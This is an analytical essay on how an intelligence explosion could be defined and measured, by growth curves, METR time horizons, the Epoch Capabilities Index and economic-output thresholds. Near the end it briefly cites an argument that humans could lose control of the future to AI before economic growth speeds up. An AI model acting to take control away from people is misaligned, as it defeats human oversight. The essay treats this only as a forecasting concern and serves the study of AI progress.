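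The same example shows a problem with using singular growth as a definition, because an observer with realistic data up to 100 couldn't tell a process that reaches infinity from one that stops at 1,000. If the model only has to fit for a while, its supporters should say for how long, and which alternative model it should fit the data better than. For instance, they might predict that the percentage growth rate will double each time capability doubles, from today's level to 100 times that level. Finite data could refute this prediction, but it concerns acceleration over a stated range, not a singularity.

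### Ceilings, floors and phases

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Lower ceilings could come from silicon chips, neural networks, a lack of training data or flaws in the first AI system. An explosion might therefore stop before it reached the limits of intelligence itself.

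The effects of new improvements can start to fade well before capability reaches its limit. In one of Burtsev's models, capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research approach, and the difficulty of progress is 2/(1 − x). If the strength of the feedback stays at 5, the reproduction number is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway and 1 at x = 0.6. Beyond that point, the effects of new improvements fade from cycle to cycle, although 40% of the possible progress remains. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start the process again.

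A minimum generation time would limit how fast capability rises, but not how high. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, improving a model's pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. Ord expects the fastest cycles to run out of gains soon if nothing else improves, because each improves only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

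Suppose that each of laboratory B's models is twice as capable as the last, and that no cycle can take less than two months.

| Month | Capability with no minimum | Capability with a two-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 42 | 128 | 128 |
| 46 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 48 | infinite | 1,024 |
| 60 | – | 65,536 |

The two cases are identical for three and a half years. After that, the laboratory with a minimum cycle time grows exponentially, at 64-fold a year.

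Ord thinks an explosion could well go through such phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes super-exponential as AI shortens the cycle, then exponential again, but much faster, once the cycle can't get any shorter. Finally, it slows as capability approaches a ceiling. If laboratory B's ceiling were a million, the fast exponential phase would end by about month 68. Whether the growth rate was rising would depend on when someone measured it. An observer in month 55 would find a constant rate and might conclude that no explosion was taking place, during its fastest part.

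### Reporting generation times

Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Generation time is measured in days or months, so nobody has to agree on a scale for intelligence first. If cycles shortened from 12 months to six and then three, continued acceleration would become more plausible. If they stayed at four months while capability rose steeply, the growth could still be dangerous, but it couldn't become singular unless the cycles started to shorten.

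A cycle could be timed from the day a model starts helping with research to the day a successor built with its help does the same. Burtsev defines the delay in his model in much the same way. This would be better than using release dates. A company that starts a new nine-month training run every three months can release a model every three months, but none of those models can benefit from a predecessor released less than nine months earlier, at least in how its training was designed.

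Laboratories would also have to report how much each cycle improved their models. Otherwise, a laboratory that split one large update into four small ones could appear to have cut its generation time to a quarter, even if its models were improving no faster.

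## Doubling times of AI capability

A laboratory that reports how long each cycle takes must also report how much each cycle improved its models, which requires a scale of capability. Forecasters often summarise progress as a doubling time, such as AI capability doubling every seven months. An intelligence explosion would then be a period in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. But "twice as capable" is meaningful only on some scales, and the same progress can speed up on one scale and slow down on another.

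### Rankings, differences and ratios

A ranking shows which of two systems is better but not by how much. On the Celsius scale, differences are meaningful too, but ratios aren't, because its zero is arbitrary. Doubling is a ratio, so a doubling time needs a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin, which starts at the lowest possible temperature.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Benchmark scores don't provide one, even though a model can't have fewer than zero correct answers. Suppose a model's score rises from 45% to 90%. Its correct answers have doubled, its errors have fallen to less than a fifth of their previous number, and its odds of answering correctly have risen elevenfold. All three figures are right, but none of them measures how much better the model has become at the subject.

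Chess has a better scale. If two players have Elo ratings of S₁ and S₂, and we ignore draws, the first player's odds of winning are

odds = 10^((S₁ − S₂)/400)

A lead of 400 Elo points gives odds of 10 to 1. Only differences in Elo are meaningful, not ratios, so the effect of doubling a rating depends on the starting point. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies a player's odds against any fixed opponent by 316, while doubling it from 2,000 to 4,000 multiplies them by 100,000.

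The odds themselves do have a true zero. Suppose chess programs gain 50 Elo points a year:

| Year | Elo rating | Odds against a player rated 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 |

Progress is linear in Elo, while the odds double every 2.4 years. Ord thinks it is unclear which is the better description.

Odds of winning are also not quite the same as ability. Lewis imagines two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will nearly always choose the better applicant, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. A rating based on job offers would put the applicants far apart in the first case and close together in the second, though neither had changed. Chess mostly avoids this problem because being good at chess is nearly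 the same as winning, but being good at research is different from beating another model on a test.

### Growth that survives a change of scale

Super-exponential growth can disappear when the scale changes, as it did in the first table of growth curves when we counted doublings instead of units. Singular growth, in which a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time, is more robust to changes of scale. The next table shows a quantity that reaches infinity after a year and the number of times it has doubled.

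| Month | Level | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 4 |
| 12 | infinite | infinite |

Both columns become infinite on the same date. Ord shows that this is true of any two measures if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm always meet this condition, so we can ask whether growth becomes infinite in finite time without first choosing between odds and Elo ratings.

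No finite record can confirm singular growth without strong assumptions about the curve. Observers can measure whether doubling times are getting shorter, but the result depends on the scale used to measure capability.

Ord's result has an exception that matters for AI. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its steps, and this error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Steps without a mistake | Average number of steps per mistake |
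|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column reaches infinity only because the agent has stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. Ord compares this to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in an early solution of Einstein's equations, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. If a definition required some measure of AI to become infinite, a system could meet it while still being worse than people at many other things.

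### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known doubling times for AI come from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its method, which has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first set had 170, mostly in software. Picking out a certain type of file from a list takes a person three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.
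2. Time skilled people on them. METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. Have each model attempt each task about eight times.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

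The curve in step 4 has a simple form:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If we take five, β is 0.86, and a model with a two-hour horizon has these chances:

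| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |
| 50 hours | 6% |

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

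### The trend and the end of the task set

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and gave new doubling times:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figures that suggest acceleration are sensitive to the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

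METR then began to run out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model succeeded at most of the tasks, leaving too few long ones to determine precisely the length at which its success rate fell to 50%. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

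On 20 November, METR published results from harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it would not by itself meet a definition of an intelligence explosion that requires the doubling time to shrink.

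### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Lewis describes it as similar to an IQ score, since it summarises the results of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. Most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, so an average score would be misleading. Epoch AI instead fits this equation to all the results at once:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

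C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. It scores 73% if its capability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. We can compare two models tested on different benchmarks if a third model has been tested on both.

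The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, so a doubling of the index has no meaning. If the slope is constant, models gain the same number of points every year, and the odds of a correct answer on any one benchmark rise by a constant factor each year. With a gain of one unit a year and an α_b of 1, scores would go from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress on the benchmark seems to speed up and then slow down, even though the index rises in a straight line.

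METR's curve has almost the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C_m. A steady slope on the index therefore corresponds roughly to a constant doubling time for the horizon. Lewis thinks the straight line on one chart and the steep curve on the other show essentially the same trend on different scales.

The choice of scale can change how large an advance looks. Lewis gives the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of 1.3, compared with 13 from GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, to Opus 4.5. Almost everyone would find the second description more sensible, but they would be relying on a judgement about AI that doesn't come from the data.

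The index also depends on the shape of σ. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark rises by 10 percentage points a year, from 50% to 90%. With the S-shaped curve and an α_b of 1, the yearly gains in capability are 0.41, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.81, so progress accelerates. With a straight line instead, the gains are equal. Lewis points out that a straight line, cut off at the ends, fits the actual benchmark data almost exactly as well.

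### Two measures and one speed-up

Progress on both the time horizon and the Epoch index seems to have sped up in 2024. Agreement between two measures is normally evidence that both are valid, but Lewis suggests that these two may share a fault.

METR's shortest tasks consist of a single step, while the longer ones require many steps to all go right. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 98% to 99%, its score on single-step tasks rises by one point, but its score on 69-step tasks rises from 25% to 50%. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and the results started to depend on the long ones. The mix of benchmarks in the Epoch index also changed, because developers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning from 2024 onwards, just as companies started to train models to reason. The newer benchmarks separate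 models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The statistical model is supposed to correct for this, and Lewis concedes that the evidence for a fault is far from conclusive.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It drops the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Models crossed the easy stretch between those dates, which could have made progress look faster than it was.

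The easy stretch can't explain the growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, when the horizon rose from about one hour to about 12 in a year, doubling about every 100 days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about 150 days, still shorter than the long-run figure of 196 days. Growth on tasks of this type probably did speed up, though we can't say exactly by how much or when it began to.

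### What the tests leave out

METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. This suggests that the doubling time may hold for messier work even if the horizon is shorter, although none of these tasks is as messy as a real research project.

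Some of the new tests from November required judgement. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A measure that omits such tasks leaves out part of what an AI would need to take over AI research. By Cronbach and Meehl's standards, a high score on the existing tests would be evidence of something, but not yet of research ability.

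Training can also raise scores by more than it raises general ability. Reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems and are rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, and most problems in the benchmarks are of that kind. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* notes that companies focus disproportionately on coding. Practising on many problems similar to the test questions is enough to raise a model's score, even if it hasn't seen the questions themselves.

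The human times are uncertain too. On a small set of tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, so a "two-hour" task might take someone who knows the project between seven and 24 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same.

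The slope would change if the error depended on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons would have grown faster than METR estimated.

The most important check is how AI affects real work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source programmers, even though the best of those models already had time horizons of around an hour. More recent models seem to speed programmers up, but METR can no longer measure this reliably with the same kind of trial, partly because some programmers refuse to work without AI on the tasks where they expect it to help most.

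Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies may have timed tasks on staff who already knew the project, which could explain part of the gap. The estimates are also extrapolated from the Epoch index rather than measured directly. Neither point clearly explains why OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that difference in growth continues, METR's doubling time won't be a good guide to how fast AI is improving at research.

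### What a doubling-time definition predicts

We could define an intelligence explosion as a period in which the time horizon keeps doubling and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table below starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and compares a constant doubling time of 131 days with one that starts at 131 days and shrinks by 15% after each doubling.

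| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | June 2027 | March 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | October 2027 |
| Infinite | never | June 2028 |

The two predictions for a working month are only three months apart, which is less than one doubling. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from more than one doubling below 12 hours to more than two above, so an observer who relied on that starting point couldn't tell which prediction had come true. The predictions for a working year are almost a year apart, and that difference is easier to detect. But METR would need tasks that take people about a year, and it would have to either wait that long to time people on them or rely on estimates. An infinite horizon in 2028 would still mean only that models had stopped failing at these kinds of tasks.

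The definition also has to name a success rate. The 50% and 80% time horizons used to grow at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in the original paper. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) infers that if a model succeeds at a task half the time, a successor will succeed 80% of the time about 14 months later. The two trends may have since diverged. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one reader observed that Opus 4.6 stands out on the 50% chart but lies almost exactly on the line through earlier models on the 80% chart.

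### How many models it takes

A single model can't show that the slope has changed, because one high reading may be a fluke. Suppose n new models arrive at equal intervals of d years, and readings have a typical error of s doublings around the trend. The standard error of the slope, in doublings a year, is

(s/d) × √(12/(n(n² − 1)))

Suppose a new model arrives every two months, and we want to distinguish a doubling time of 131 days from the old one of 196 days. We accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

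| Typical error of a reading | Models needed | Months from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a doubling | 7 | 12 |
| Half a doubling | 10 | 18 |
| One doubling | 16 | 30 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 implies an error of about 0.9 doublings, close to the last row. This may be too pessimistic, since some of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models alike. But the calculation assumes that we know the old slope exactly and when the change would have happened. An observer who also has to find the date of the change needs more models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models for 2024 and early 2025, so they placed little confidence in the faster trend.

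A sudden jump can also look like a change of slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found an acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the index, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with different sets of models. The points fitted quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump adds to capability only once, so a forecast for two years later depends heavily on how much of the change was a jump rather than a lasting increase in slope.

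### Why faster doubling does not show its cause

Before METR had tested Claude Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four reasons why the model might be ahead of the trend. The lead might be a fluke. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it couldn't keep repeating. Models might have learned general skills for planning and correcting errors, which help with tasks of any length. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. One estimate was that AI had made the researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd expected this to make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute.

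Only the last of these is the feedback that Good described, but all four would produce a high reading on the same chart. They differ in what should happen next. After a fluke, later models should return to the old line. If the cause was a burst of compute, the slope should fall back once spending can no longer grow as fast. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' compute, because companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little.

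Data on training compute would help to separate the explanations. Suppose the doubling time of the horizon falls from eight months to four, so that the horizon doubles three times a year instead of 1.5 times. If training compute grew fourfold a year before the change and sixteenfold a year after it, compute went from two doublings a year to four. The horizon then doubled 0.75 times per doubling of compute in both periods, so the extra compute may account for the whole speed-up. If compute had kept growing fourfold a year, something else must have improved, though AI need not have been the cause.

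## Definitions by economic output

Capability scores have no natural zero, and AI companies can raise them by training models on problems that resemble the tests. Real economic output, the value of goods and services adjusted for inflation, largely avoids both problems. It has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that it has doubled. A company also can't raise it much by training models to score well, because somebody has to buy what the models produce. Output is also closer than a test score to what most people care about.

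Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that growth in computing matters to the economy only in proportion to how much people spend on computing. He estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Yet US productivity growth has been slow since about 1970.

### Four thresholds

Cunningham quotes the main definitions word for word. Nordhaus dates a Singularity to when economic growth crosses 20% a year. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth requires world output to grow by more than 30% in a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires it to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, a rise of more than 30%. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling AI's takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles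 in a single year, and fast otherwise.

| Definition | Growth required | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 20% a year | 3.8 years |
| Davidson | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% above the previous peak | 2.6 years, if output never falls |
| Christiano, four-year doubling | 19% a year on average | 4 years |
| Christiano, one-year doubling | 100% a year | 1 year |

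At 3% growth, output takes 23 years to double, so all of these are far from normal experience. They can still disagree with one another. In this invented history, AI starts to speed up growth, a war interrupts it, and growth then resumes:

| Year | World output | Growth | Threshold crossed for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | |
| 1 | 103 | 3% | |
| 2 | 126 | 22% | Nordhaus |
| 3 | 95 | −25% | |
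| 4 | 128 | 35% | Davidson |
| 5 | 170 | 33% | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| 6 | 350 | 106% | Christiano's one-year doubling |

The recovery from the war is explosive growth by Davidson's definition but not by Erdil and Besiroglu's, because output in year 4 is barely above its old peak of 126. By Christiano's test the takeoff is fast, since output rose by only 65% in the best four-year period before the final year. If output had stayed at 126 during the war and then grown at the same rates, it would have passed 220 in year 5, more than double its level in year 1, and the takeoff would have been slow. A war can therefore change whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow, even if AI develops in the same way.

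Whether a gain in output crosses the thresholds also depends on how long it takes. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which full automation raises world output tenfold and no further. If output grows 30% a year, the increase takes just under nine years and counts as explosive. If the same increase takes 50 years, growth averages only 4.7% a year, which crosses none of the thresholds.

### Slow and fast takeoffs

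Christiano expected AI that could produce growth of perhaps 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that could produce 100%. His test is about the order of events, and people can apply it to the past by replacing the doubling times of one and four years with any n and 4n years. AI Impacts, a research group, found that output seems to have doubled this abruptly only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some time between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which makes the Industrial Revolution slow by this standard.

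The test assumes that output will one day double within a year. If that never happens, there is no "first" one-year doubling for the four-year doubling to precede. Because "fast" here means "not slow", a literal reader might then have to call permanent 3% growth a fast takeoff.

It can also give a surprising answer when AI progress is smooth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. A reader replying to the post supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for people and that its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI went from producing almost nothing to matching people. With a little ordinary growth, that also doubled total output, so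 the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI's output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, and total output rises from 1.125 to 2.25 times people's output. In the four years before that, AI had added only 12.5% to the total, so the takeoff counts as fast. In both cases, AI's output grows exponentially at a constant rate. Christiano's test therefore measures how suddenly AI affects the economy, which is useful for planning, but it doesn't detect an intelligence explosion.

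### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus wanted signs that would appear before growth reached 20%. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy. If σ is below 1, production still depends on labour, and growth falls towards the growth rate of the labour force however fast computers improve. If σ is above 1, capital gradually replaces labour.

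In his main simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and σ is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Once capital does nearly all the work, the result is a Type I explosion, as in the earlier example where machines produce all goods, except that capital improves by 10% a year instead of 2%. If the economy invests 20% of its output and each unit of capital at first produces 0.5 units of output a year, annual growth starts at 20% and reaches about 30% after seven years and about 50% after 14.

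Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model has no feedback from AI to AI research, so the signs that precede a Singularity in Nordhaus's sense may not be the signs of an intelligence explosion.

### Six tests, then and now

Nordhaus derived six tests and applied them to US data up to about 2015. He concluded that the Singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in the version published in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now tracks three of the six tests, with ratings last updated on 1 July 2026. The latest official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December.

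| Sign of an approaching Singularity | Nordhaus's 2017 finding | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Stanford omits it as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s | Stanford sees no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Still rising; labour's share at a record low |
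| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio was falling slowly | Stanford omits it because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but over a century from dominance | Still rising on Stanford's measures |
| Statistics miss large productivity gains | Negative: no broad gains in industries that use IT | Stanford omits it for lack of regular data |

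The first test matters most because everything in the model depends on σ, but economists can't tell from the data whether σ is above or below 1. The fourth is hard to interpret because Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output, while Stanford expects it eventually to fall as each machine produces more. Part of the disagreement may be about whether a faster chip counts as more capital, as it does in Nordhaus's quality-adjusted figures. Until economists agree on that, the same observation could count for or against a Singularity.

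Productivity looks better than it did in 2017. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But single quarters are noisy. The bureau's August release put second-quarter growth at only 1.4%. Its first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), which it later revised up by 1.3 points. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%.

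Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is an acceleration from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Total output in the same sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter. Even if that rate continued, output would take more than 14 years to double, far longer than the 3.8 years that Nordhaus's threshold implies. An error of one or two percentage points in the growth rate would not close that gap.

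The clearest change is in labour's share of income. According to the bureau, it fell from 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 and 52.7% in the third, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a similar decline on a different measure, with pay and benefits on track to make up less than half of gross domestic income this year, for the first time since 1929.

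In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%. He extrapolated the trend since 2000 and got a date of about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share going to capital and everything else except pay is now 47.3%. At his rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096, so pay's record low share hardly changes his forecast. At the pace of the last three quarters, it would reach 80% in about 2049. Three quarters is much too short a period for a forecast, but the gap of almost 50 years shows how much the date depends on which trend is used.

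Stanford's lab added other signs, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for 12 in all. It rates a sign as strong evidence of a transformation if the figure is higher than 95% of simulated histories, and as mild evidence if it is higher than 80%. In July it rated two signs as strong, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. We would expect two or three of the 12 to be mild or strong by chance, so six is more than expected, though the signs overlap a good deal.

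However, those simulations assume that earlier trends stopped in 2010. Capital's share can earn a "strong" rating just by continuing a rise that began long before modern AI, and the lab says this has happened. According to an earlier version of the tracker, its indicators are consistent with explosive growth but "not necessarily proof" of it.

### Other reasons for the same figures

Productivity can rise for reasons that have little to do with AI. Fortune (2026) quotes an economist at Capital Economics who noted that output in the information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. He took this as a sign that AI was contributing a lot, but he also thought the earlier job cuts were probably a correction for overhiring during the pandemic. AI can't have added much to productivity in the year to mid-2025, at least. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP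 growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in 4.1% of working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If it made each of those hours 25% more productive, the increase in use would have raised productivity by only 0.4%.

Building AI also adds to output before anyone knows whether the AI is useful, and would do so even if the data centres stood idle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) reports that the five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice that in 2026. The expected increase of about $380 billion is more than 1% of a year's output in an economy of roughly $30 trillion, before subtracting imported chips.

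Labour's share is even harder to interpret. Nordhaus counts everything except pay as capital's share, including royalties on minerals and the depreciation of equipment. If companies buy more chips that wear out or become obsolete within a few years, depreciation rises and labour's share falls, even if no machine has replaced a worker. Nordhaus wrote that economists had a poor understanding of why capital's share had risen, and that more research was needed to connect the rise with computing.

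### What output can miss

An explosion could also happen without showing up in output. If an AI company's annual sales rose from $50 billion to $100 billion in a year, that would add less than 0.05% to world output. Its models might have become a thousand times more efficient in the same year, particularly if it kept the best ones for its own research.

Even when companies sell such models, output may not reflect how much better they are. Suppose AI can produce half of a fixed basket of goods and makes that half ten times cheaper. The same spending then buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the figure rises only to 2, because the other half costs as much as before. Real statistics update the basket, but Nordhaus found that the share of Americans' spending that went to the goods whose prices fell fastest had tended to shrink slightly, so rapid progress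 in those goods counted for slightly less over time.

Output may give little warning of explosive growth even when automation is spread across the whole economy. In the model from which Davidson and colleagues derived their 13% threshold for explosive growth, automating 8% of tasks in every sector only doubles the economy's steady growth rate. An economy could be more than halfway to the threshold while growing at 5% a year, which governments might well mistake for an ordinary boom.

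Companies also need time to change how they work, as they did with steam and electricity. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that humans could lose control of the future to AI before economic growth speeds up at all. If so, a definition based on output would identify the explosion too late for people to respond, or never.

This delay makes output a weak test of what happens inside laboratories unless a forecaster also says how quickly AI will spread. For example, someone might predict that world output will grow by 20% in some year within a decade of the first fully automated AI laboratory. Ten years of 3% growth would refute that prediction but would not show whether AI had stopped improving or companies had been slow to use it.

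## Years of AI progress compressed into one

Economic output can lag years behind progress in laboratories, so some forecasters measure years of AI progress instead. They ask how many years of progress, at the pace of an earlier period, happen in one calendar year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AI automates AI research.

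An exact version would be that an intelligence explosion occurs when AI makes at least N years of progress, at the average pace of a stated reference period, within one year. Given an index of capability, the calculation is

years of progress = rise in the index this year / average yearly rise in the reference period

If a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year and rises by 45 this year, AI has made three years of progress at the old rate. Both figures are differences, so the index doesn't need a true zero, and the size of its unit cancels out. This test therefore suits the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling a score has no meaning. It also doesn't require anyone to observe an infinite quantity.

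### How the choices change the verdict

Suppose an index rises by 8 points in each of the first two years, by 16 in each of the next two, and by 32 in the fifth.

| Reference period | Years of progress in year 5 | If N is 2 | If N is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 4 | Explosion | Explosion |
| Years 1–4 | 2.7 | Explosion | No explosion |
| Years 3–4 | 2 | Explosion | No explosion |

A very old reference period makes the definition too easy to meet. If the pace of progress rises by only 10% a year, then after 12 years each year contains about three years of progress at the original pace, and few people would call that an explosion. But if the reference is always the previous year, a laboratory that doubles its pace and keeps it there meets N = 2 only in the first year. A fixed reference period that ended only a year or two ago avoids both problems.

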